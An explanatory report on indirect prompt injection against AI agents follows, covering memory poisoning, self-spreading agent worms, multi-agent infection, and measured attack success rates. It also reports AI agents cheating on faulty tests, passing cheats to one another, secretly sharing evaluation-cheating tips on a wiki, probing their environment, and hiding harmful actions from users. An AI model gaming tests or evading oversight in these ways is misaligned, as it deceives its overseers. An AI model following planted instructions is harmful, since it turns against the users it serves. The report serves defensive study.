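An attack that reaches an agent's memory can continue after its source is gone. Even if a hotel removes a hidden instruction from its website, or the user deletes a hostile email, the assistant still has what it saved. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference may leak every invoice from then on.

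Memory can also delay the harm, which makes its cause harder to find. In Yang and colleagues' first set of tests, four of the five memory systems stored some form of the planted text in about 98% of runs, but the agents acted on it immediately in only 21 to 25%. A user who sees the assistant finish a task properly therefore can't conclude that an attack has failed. The delay also weakens safeguards that check only the current session, because the assistant may have read the page that caused it to recommend the wrong travel company weeks earlier.

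Stored notes can also make manipulation more personal. Microsoft says an assistant may remember a user's communication style, past projects, key contacts and recurring tasks. In the 2023 test, Bing Chat had to coax the user into revealing his profession and his name. An assistant with good notes could have both from the start and use them to make a false offer more convincing. Greshake and colleagues reasonably expected personalised assistants to increase this risk, but none of these studies measured whether a profile makes people easier to deceive.

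Finally, a stored instruction can make the assistant keep fetching new orders from the attacker, which is the command-and-control stage of promptware. Brodt and colleagues compare the result to a "controllable trojan". In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated storing instructions and fetching new ones in separate tests. Rehberger wrote that his attack on ChatGPT could technically have combined the two, though his demonstration focused on stealing conversations. A user who finds the stored instruction also can't tell from it what orders the attacker will send later.

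### One compromised session or 37?

A calculation shows how much persistence could matter. Suppose each session with the travel assistant has a 1% chance of including a successful injection, and the user has 100 sessions. Without memory, the expected number of compromised sessions is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

Now suppose that the system stores every successful injection, that nobody removes it, and that it is active in all later sessions. Session number t is then clean only if the assistant has avoided a successful injection in all of the first t sessions, which has a probability of 0.99^t. The expected number of compromised sessions is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t for t from 1 to 100:

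100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 37

The chance that a session is compromised rises from 1% in the first session to about 40% in the fiftieth and 63% in the hundredth. Few users would have the average number of compromised sessions, which is 37. About 37% of users would never meet a successful injection and would have none, while the others would have 59 on average.

The figure of 37 is an upper bound because all three assumptions are worst cases. The total would be lower if the system failed to store the injection, a later search did not return it, the model ignored it, or the user deleted it.

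Yang and colleagues tested how far real memory systems fall short of the worst case. They gave agents sequences of tasks, added one hostile text to a tool result in the first session, and checked whether the agents pursued the attacker's aim in later sessions. Across five memory systems, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 8 to 21% of later tasks. When the researchers had another model refine the text for each memory system, the range rose to 9 to 46%.

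The effect was much weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the agents switched between four kinds of work. The agents then followed the planted text in only 0 to 5% of later tasks, largely because searches returned it less often.

The table uses some of these rates instead of the assumption that a stored injection is always active. Each later session counts as a separate chance for the injection to take effect.

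| Chance that a stored injection takes effect in a later session | Where the figure comes from | Expected compromised sessions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No memory | 1 |
| 5% | Highest rate after a long ordinary history | 3.4 |
| 8% | Lowest rate for the unrefined text | 4.8 |
| 21% | Highest rate for the unrefined text | 10.6 |
| 46% | Highest rate for the refined text | 20.5 |
| 100% | Worst case | 37.2 |

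These totals are rough because Yang and colleagues' rates include texts that the agents ignored from the start, while the calculation covers only injections that had already succeeded once, which might be more likely to work again. Still, a stored injection that fails in most sessions could plausibly multiply the number of compromised sessions by three to ten.

A long history may also protect users less than the 5% suggests. In *MemPoison* (2026), increasing the memory from 50 to 500 records reduced the corruption rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, but the rate was still 39 to 44%. Yang and colleagues' rates are probably lower partly because they counted every later task, including many that had little to do with the planted text. For example, a false note about emergency bookings has no effect when the user asks for restaurants, but it matters a great deal when a flight is cancelled.

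Memory design can also make a large difference. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory into the context window at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model runs a search.

For each type of attack, multiplying the share of attempts that reached memory by the share of those that affected a later, related request gives the share that succeeded at both steps. This averages about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Results with other models could differ, and some tests gave the agent the hostile text directly instead of having it fetch the text with a tool. But the comparison suggests that a more helpful memory also exposes users to a greater risk of poisoning.

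### Can users find and delete a planted memory?

Users can look at what an assistant has saved and delete anything suspicious. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists saved memories in its settings, where users can remove them one by one or turn the feature off. ChatGPT has similar controls and also offers temporary chats that don't use memory. Clearing the whole memory deletes useful notes too, but it can greatly reduce the risk. On the worst-case assumptions above, a user who cleared it after every 20 sessions would expect about 10 compromised sessions out of 100 instead of 37.

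Users can only do this if they think of it. Microsoft advises people to check their assistant's memory, but says those who suspected a problem wouldn't know how to check or fix it. TechRadar's reporter believes that many users never look at the memory settings, though neither source gives a figure.

Even a user who looks through an agent's memory may not recognise a planted entry. A note saying that they are 102 years old would stand out, but a preference for a particular travel company would seem ordinary. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, so the user may be unable to check it. They also tested four injection filters. The best caught 84% of attacks with recognisable warning signs, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate content. Forcepoint has proposed recording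 the source of each memory and asking the user to confirm any that contradict an older one.

The settings page may not show everything that acts as memory. A hostile email in the user's archive doesn't appear in a list of saved notes, and the assistant could read the email again after the user deletes the note that came from it. On a service with a shared memory, a user has no obvious way to inspect a record that another customer's questions created.

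An agent can also copy a planted instruction into new memory entries when it acts on the instruction and then saves a record of the task. Yang and colleagues found this in all five memory systems. With the unrefined text, planted material resurfaced in some later tasks, and 18 to 40% of those tasks involved entries that the agent had written or changed after the original attack. A user who deleted the first entry would still have had the others.

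## Can an attack spread from one agent to others?

An agent that copies a planted instruction into its own notes can also copy it into something another agent reads. Since 2024, researchers have spread such instructions between agents in closed tests, but by late 2026 nobody had publicly documented an attack spreading this way among real users.

### How one agent reaches another

Suppose the travel assistant is a team of agents. One reads the mail, one compares hotels, one pays, and a coordinator assigns the work. If a hotel review hijacks the hotel agent, that agent can put false information or instructions in its report to the coordinator. It can also save them in a document or memory that the other agents use. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that several applications might share such a memory. If the developer lets agents delegate tasks to each other, the hotel agent may also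 be able to ask the payment agent to make a payment.

These channels stay within one user's system, but email can carry an attack outside it. When the assistant emails the conference organiser, the organiser's own assistant may process the message. Text from a hotel review could then reach the organiser's system, even though the organiser never searched for a hotel.

Ordinary mistakes spread in the same way. If the mail agent misreads the conference dates, the hotel agent finds a room for the wrong nights and the payment agent pays for it, though both have done their own jobs correctly. Such a cascading failure can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who can cause the first mistake doesn't have to do anything more to cause the later ones.

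### Why agents trust each other's output

Agents must act on each other's output to work together. For example, a payment agent has to trust the coordinator's instruction to pay for a room. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) argues that prompt injection spreads through this same trust.

A developer can tell the hotel agent to treat every web page as untrusted. But the coordinator sees only the hotel agent's report, which comes from inside the system. Suppose the hotel agent reports that the hotel wants a deposit paid into a particular account. Unless the report also records that this came from a guest review, the coordinator can't distinguish it from something the hotel agent established itself. The report's wording may also mislead the coordinator. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that how a passage sounds can influence a model more than the label showing its source, and a hijacked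 agent's report probably sounds much like any other.

### Worms that travel by email

A computer worm is malware that copies itself and spreads to other machines, often without anyone clicking anything. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues got their synthetic assistant to forward a hostile email, but they did not show that a second assistant would then obey it.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested the whole cycle. They named their worm Morris II after the internet worm of 1988. It relied on text that made a model repeat the text in its output and do something harmful as well. They tested it with ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini Pro and LLaVA, a model that also processes images, and it spread by two routes:

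- A hostile email entered the assistant's document store and stayed there until a later message caused the assistant to retrieve it. The assistant's reply then carried the text onward, along with private data.
- An email with an image attached led the assistant to send it on immediately, which spread spam.

The researchers wrote the email assistant themselves, ran the victims as virtual machines on their own laptops and used their own mail, so that no worm could escape.

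An updated version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed US energy company whose internal mail became public. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in one configuration, about one in five messages the assistant wrote compromised a new assistant. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each compromised assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days.

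These rates apply to a test population of email assistants that automatically store and retrieve incoming mail. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let m be the number of people an infected assistant writes to, s the share of them with a vulnerable assistant, and p the chance that a message compromises such an assistant. The average number of new infections is then

R = m × s × p

The worm grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. The table assumes that each infected assistant writes to 50 people. The 20% comes from the Morris II tests, and the other figures are illustrative.

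| Recipients with a vulnerable assistant | Chance that a message compromises it | New infections per infected assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10 |
| 10% | 20% | 1 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.1 |

If each infected assistant infects 10 others, one infection leads to 10 more, then 100, then 1,000. But when the average is 0.1, ten infected assistants produce only one new infection. A worm that spreads quickly in a laboratory could therefore die out in ordinary email. However, the share of vulnerable recipients is likely to rise as more people let assistants answer for them.

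### Spread within a team of agents

Lee and Tiwari (2024) found in *Prompt Infection* that self-copying prompts spread between agents in the same system even when the agents did not share all their messages. Brodt and colleagues describe AgentHopper, a demonstration of an attack on coding assistants that spread through the repositories where programmers keep and share code.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could persuade each other to adopt a new goal. Six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent's instructions gave it an ideology to spread, in wording that another model had refined over several rounds. At first this agent could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the ideology.

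The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, the agents abandoned their task and began probing the closed environment they ran in. Harmless ideas spread more widely. For example, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale welfare and started a project to preserve whale sounds.

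Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses a "real but currently limited risk". In their experiment, they infected the first agent from the start through its own instructions. An outsider would have to infect it through a web page or an email, a difficult step that the experiment skipped.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested how an attacker could first get into a multi-agent system. It tried 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents built to resemble a commercial one, and 31.2% of attempts succeeded. That figure counts successful injections and gives little indication of how many agents each one reached.

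In June 2026, OpenAI's automated attack tester, GPT-Red, found prompt injections that copy themselves, a finding OpenAI published in September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the email and file tests used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, while a test on the workplace chat service Slack used GPT-5.5. In the email example, the agent included the hostile message it had just read in its reply. In other examples, an agent copied the attack and also deleted a folder of reports or removed a security scan from a build script. All the tests were simulated, and the published examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents infecting each other.

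### What has happened outside closed tests

The other experiments also ran in closed settings, including those in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which studied spread across different agent platforms. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that Morris II shows such a worm is feasible, not that one has appeared on public email systems. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses an LLM to break into computers through software flaws, so it doesn't need an assistant to obey planted text. The researchers kept it in a contained virtual network.

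In one public case, agents influenced a real website and possibly each other, but there was no outside attacker. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki, in May and June 2026, and nobody noticed until late August (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*). The agents used the wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI was running on them, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI called this misalignment, which means that an AI system fails to follow human intentions. The edits show that agents exchanged advice, but not how many of them cheated because of it.

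### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Controlled experiments can measure that effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and most used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

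When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The acceptance of a cheat seems to have influenced agents more than the fact that it came from a teammate. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat, attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. But one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, even though they had no example to copy. In teams, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

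Rejecting a cheat therefore reduced cheating but did not stop it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record showed agents a method that worked, as well as implying that cheating was allowed. Since every honest solution failed, that would explain why agents still cheated after seeing a rejected cheat.

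The effect also varied by model. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and none of the code was labelled "accepted". When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents.

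The planted cheater can't account for all of this cheating. In the first round, about 21 of the 191 other agents (11%) cheated, but only the planted agent's six neighbours had seen its code. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate test, where seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. Cheating also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

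### What carries over to deliberate attacks

Vaid's results give good reason to think that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team. They also suggest that an attacker would gain a lot by getting one harmful contribution past an automatic check, because other agents may take the approval as permission. After a warning from an honest agent, 82% of agents copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one.

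The 94% figure does not apply to data theft or fraud, because the cheat helped each agent pass its own test, whereas forwarding a user's mail to a stranger does not help an agent finish a programming task. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, which also suggests a lower rate for these attacks. An attack that looks like a way to complete the job, such as the invented licence fee that Zscaler found, would be a closer parallel, but Vaid did not test one.

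The cheating also did not last the way a planted instruction can. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The earlier agents did not write their notes to influence anyone, but an attacker would.

### Where one compromised agent does most damage

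A team of n agents has n − 1 communication links if all messages go through a coordinating agent, and n(n − 1)/2 if all agents can message each other directly. For six agents, this is the difference between 5 links and 15, and for 256 agents, between 255 and 32,640. Having fewer links gives hostile text fewer ways to spread, and the developer can check everything that passes through the coordinator.

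But an attacker who hijacks the coordinator may reach every other agent. In the calendar attack on Gemini, for example, the planted instruction reached the home controls through the coordinating model.

In a peer network, the damage depends more on what the compromised agent can access and whom it can contact. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that outsiders can usually reach only the few agents that face the public, while agents deeper in the system may have more power. An attack has to survive several steps to reach those deeper agents. In one test, the infected agent could message only one colleague, who could message the rest. The ideologies spread much less because they rarely got past that colleague. But the researchers had refined most of this text for a network where every agent could message every other, so an attacker who prepared for the longer route might do better.

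The pattern of links between agents may also affect how far cheating spreads. In Vaid's clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, so cheating tended to circulate among the same agents. It reached 26% of agents in these networks and 34% in networks with random links, though the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference.

Warnings slowed the spread in both studies. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to each agent's instructions made the coding teams almost immune, and warnings from honest agents held cheating in Vaid's networks to 12% instead of 30% after three rounds. Using different models in one team might also help. Text that converts one Gemini 3 Flash agent will probably convert the next, but it may stop spreading when it reaches a model that ignores it.

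## How common are these attacks, and how often do they succeed?

Most of the evidence so far comes from demonstrations that attacks are possible. Users also need to know how likely an assistant is to encounter hostile text and how likely that text is to work. Researchers have mostly measured these separately, by scanning the web for planted instructions and testing how often agents follow them.

### Planted instructions on the public web

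Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, which are roughly equivalent to websites. Articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, grouping similar ones, and kept 12,075 of 27,860. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, supplied more instances, bringing the total to 15,387 on 11,722 pages.

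54 templates account for 95% of these instances. The most common one, with 3,504 instances, is a request for random numbers. Others are requests for a story or for the same words repeated many times.

In the Common Crawl part of the data, site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that other people post on a site, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. The remaining 1.8%, or 220 instances, were in comments and similar contributions from visitors. A hostile hotel review, a standard example of indirect prompt injection, belongs to this last group.

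Many operators seem to want to stop AI systems from copying their pages, or to find out which visitors are bots. The table shows the instructions' apparent purposes across all three data sources. The counts overlap because one instruction can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Asks for random or endless output |
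| Protecting content | 4,093 | Forbids reuse of personal details or copyrighted text |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | Asks an AI system to give itself away in its answer |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Tells the model to drop its task, for no obvious reason |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Asks for praise, a citation or a good review |
| Data theft | 13 | Asks for confidential instructions or other secrets |

Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft asked for the system's own instructions, and revealing those would mainly harm its developer. Another 157 instances, counted under disruption, contained commands, such as deleting a database table, that could harm a user whose agent runs them.

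Visitors to the pages would not see about 87% of the instructions. Most of the hidden ones are in places that browsers don't display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers a server sends with it. The instructions also tend to stay up for a long time. Of the affected pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

### Do models obey them?

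Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions from their collection and gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They asked each model to summarise the page, then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead.

Models complied most often when they received the page as plain text, in 3.9% of trials overall and 8.0% of trials with small models. In the three formats that kept the page's structure, the overall rates were between 0.2% and 1.1%. The researchers think the structure helps a model recognise that a passage is hidden.

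However, the rates are low partly because the models sometimes failed to answer. Pages that include all their code are long, and about a fifth to a quarter of the trials in the two longest formats ended in an error. In six other cases, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

Most of these instructions were also crude and not adapted to a particular model. The trials show how models respond to the instructions that were on the web in 2025, when the worst outcome was usually a spoiled summary. They did not test whether an agent would go on to send an email or make a payment.

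### One page in 124,000

Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages:

1,200,000,000 / 9,676 ≈ 124,000

An assistant that opened 50 random pages from the archive every day would come across an affected page about once in seven years.

A user's exposure depends on which sites they visit, though. The 10,000 most popular domains had lower rates of injection than obscure ones, but shopping and job sites had higher rates than other sites, even among fairly popular domains. Most of the affected pages pose little danger to a user, so in that respect the figure overstates the risk.

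It is too low in other respects. The researchers' list of phrases misses instructions in unusual wording, in other languages or in pictures. It might well have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like ordinary business correspondence. A website can also send a harmless page to people and ordinary crawlers and a hostile one to AI agents. Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* describes a test in which the researcher Shaked Zychlinski used this method successfully against agents running on 2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

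A larger gap is that web scans don't cover email. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney reports a laboratory test for Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email took over a summarising program every time. The program had no safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about commercial assistants. But an attacker who wants one person's data can email that person directly, regardless of how many hostile web pages exist.

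### Live attempts at fraud and destruction

Google scanned Common Crawl too. Its team searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the purpose of each match, and then checked the results by hand. The team scanned several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues' data come from just before this rise, so their count may already be too low.

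Google gave no absolute numbers, so the 32% increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The attempts were also unsophisticated, and the team saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

Security companies have described more serious attempts. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) lists live pages that tell agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, make a donation, take out a subscription or buy running shoes. But the most common aim in its data was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past automated moderators (9.5%). Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's intent, so a single line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as "critical", however unlikely any agent is to obey it.

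A month later, Sewani presented ten live examples for Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. He argues that similar wording on several sites suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". But Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse among requests for random numbers and stories, and saw no evidence of coordination, so people may be copying one another.

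Some of Sewani's examples are also less alarming than they look. One page containing a request for AI assistants to reveal a secret key may be a puzzle, because it also mentions a "flag", the usual word for the prize in a hacking contest. The $5,000 payment request he cites comes from a site also on Unit 42's list, so it isn't a separate case. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and neither report identifies a victim.

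### What determined attackers achieve

Contests show how often attacks succeed when people try hard. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

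Each scenario let the attacker write part of an email, file or web page that an agent read while working for its user. In one, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and another model graded the reply.

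The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Resistance was only weakly related to scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and not to a statistically significant degree. This gives little support to the idea that more capable models will automatically be harder to hijack.

Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. That is reasonable given how much participants knew, but the way the contest counted successes makes the rates look lower.

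Requiring the action to be hidden lowered the success rate considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of cases, but its reply met the other criteria in only about half of those. A user who learns from the reply that the agent has marked an email as read can undo this, but a payment or a stolen file is harder to recover.

The rates also include participants' failed experiments. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models.

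All these models date from 2025 or earlier. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026. It has also set up a three-week public competition with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which should give a better idea of the risk to users.

### Attacks that leave the user's task intact

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher success rates for attacks on web agents in a simulated online shop. It tested two agent programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker could do only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as write a review, set its rating or edit a product's details.

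The researchers prepared the hostile texts in advance and ran each case three times with each combination of program and model. Of the 3,168 runs, 1,872 were indirect attacks. In the others, the attacker altered the user's request. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that achieved the attacker's goal. A model judged whether this had happened, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the program and model.

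Attacks aimed at the user, rather than at sellers or the shop, succeeded in about half of runs but disrupted the user's task in fewer than 19%. Wang and colleagues use the term "stealthy parasitism" for attacks that succeed while the agent still completes the user's task, as with the slanted hotel recommendation. Their figures imply that this happened in at least about 31% of these runs, because even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack, subtracting 19% from about 50% leaves about 31%.

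Attacks worked best when the attacker's goal was similar to the user's. Getting the agent to buy a different product of the same type worked in 71 to 79% of runs, compared with 28 to 31% for a product of another type. For goals unrelated to buying, the rate was 6% with BrowserUse and 28% with NanoBrowser. It may therefore be easier to get a travel assistant to choose the wrong hotel than to get it to steal email.

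Attackers can also use images instead of page text. In a small experiment without customer ratings, adding false promotional claims to the picture of one pack of Diet Pepsi raised how often agents chose it from 10% to 77%. Searching the page's text for suspicious phrases would not find these claims.

Some attacks failed only because the agent never reached the planted instruction. In one set of BrowserUse tests, the attack succeeded 71% of the time when the agent started from the shop's home page and 97% when it started at the planted instruction. Wang and colleagues conclude that their rates may be a lower bound for more capable agents, which would reach the planted instruction more often. That is plausible if newer models are no better at resisting such instructions, but the study tested only two models from 2025, in one shop.

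### What developers report about their own models

AI developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks on the browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The lower rate is the relevant one for users of the finished product, while developers who build on the model without those safeguards need the higher one.

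Attacks are also much more likely to succeed when they are repeated. An earlier VentureBeat article describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten would be enough to reach

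1 − (1 − 0.178)^10 ≈ 86%

The actual rate was still below that after 200 attempts, so the attempts were far from independent. The attacker probably succeeded quickly in some situations and failed every time in others, a difference that an average can hide.

In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. This is a good result, but it doesn't prove that an attack is impossible. Even if the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

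Results from different cards are hard to compare. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for coding attacks that adapt to the model, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 scored zero in its coding test, but the tests may have differed, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is weaker. Outside benchmarks are more useful for comparisons, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark run by Gray Swan.

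OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score, where higher is better, and covered only known attacks on connectors. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August update to the GPT-5.6 card gave average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for the Sol model, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These are the relevant rates for someone whose assistant reads other people's text. Direct attacks on Sol by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time.

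### How to read an attack success rate

The table sets the main tests side by side. All rates are for indirect attacks.

| Test | Attacker | Tries | Agent's task | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from live web pages | Authors of the pages, unaware of the test | One per instruction, format and model | Summarise a page | The model follows the instruction | 0.2–3.9% by format; 8.0% for small models on plain text |
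| Arena | 464 people who could see the conversation | 271,588 in total | Use tools, write code or operate a computer | Usually a harmful action and a reply that hides it | 0.5–8.5% by model |
| Simulated shop | Prepared texts in reviews and product details | Three per case and agent | Shop online | An action that achieves the attacker's goal | 42–69% by agent |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Developer's test | 1, then up to 200 | Operate a computer | A breach within that number of tries | 17.8%, then 78.6% |
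| Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's test | Counted per attempt | Browse the web | The attack takes over the agent | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
| GPT-5.6 | Developer's test | Average over test environments | Work with outside content | A successful attack | 2.94–3.77% by model |

Most of the difference between the Arena and the shop comes from what the researchers counted. The Arena's total includes every attack idea that failed, and the agent's reply had to conceal most of the successful attacks. In the shop, the researchers used finished texts, did not require concealment, and often pursued goals close to the user's own. Both tests included GPT-5, so weaker models in one test do not alone explain the gap.

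A user's chance of becoming a victim depends both on how likely hostile text is to reach the agent and on how often that text succeeds, so none of these rates measures it alone. For random pages from Common Crawl, multiplying the one in 124,000 chance of encountering hostile text by the 3.9% success rate for plain text gives about one spoiled summary in 3.2 million pages. For someone whose assistant will read a hostile email they have just received, the chance of exposure is 100% instead of one in 124,000.

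A low success rate per attempt may also understate the risk, because attackers can practise. At 0.5%, it takes about 200 attempts on average to find a text that works. An attacker can make those attempts on his own account, where no victim will notice the failures, and send out only the text that succeeded. The reruns in the Arena suggest that such a text would often work again on the same model, though a real mailbox will differ from the one he practised on.

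Even a low success rate can mean many victims among a company's users. If an attacker sends one message to each of 100,000 users and 0.5% of the messages work, 500 people are affected, although each user had only a 1 in 200 chance of being affected.

### Mostly pranks, or the start of serious crime?

Most of the attacks found on the public web so far seem to be pranks, protests or advertising. Khodayari and colleagues classified 13 of their 15,387 instances as data theft, and most of the people behind the attacks Google found seemed to be experimenting or joking. Google suggests that criminals may have judged such attacks not worth the effort, because until recently they seemed exotic and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably.

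Google expects this to change, because agents have become more capable and attackers are using them to automate their own work. The Arena gives this view some support, since people offered a modest prize found thousands of successful attacks in three weeks. The lack of serious attacks on the web therefore probably has more to do with motive than with difficulty. Criminals have also shown an interest in other people's assistants, which the malicious Nx packages used to search for passwords.

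The most damaging attacks would also be the hardest to count. Web crawlers can't find attacks emailed to selected victims, and victims can't report what an agent has hidden from them. The scans are therefore not good evidence about email attacks, but the difficulty of detecting such thefts doesn't show that they are happening.

Because the starting point is unknown, the 32% rise is consistent with either reading. Repeating the same scan every few months and reporting absolute counts would show whether attempts at theft and fraud are growing faster than the jokes. Confirmed losses that investigators had traced to a planted instruction would be stronger evidence, provided that the victims noticed the losses.

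## Which defences work, and how far?

Some defences make a model less likely to follow hostile text, and others limit the harm if it does. Researchers often compare them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four settings: office work, the chat service Slack, banking and travel. It measures the attack success rate and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. The second measure is needed because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing.

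### Training and filtering

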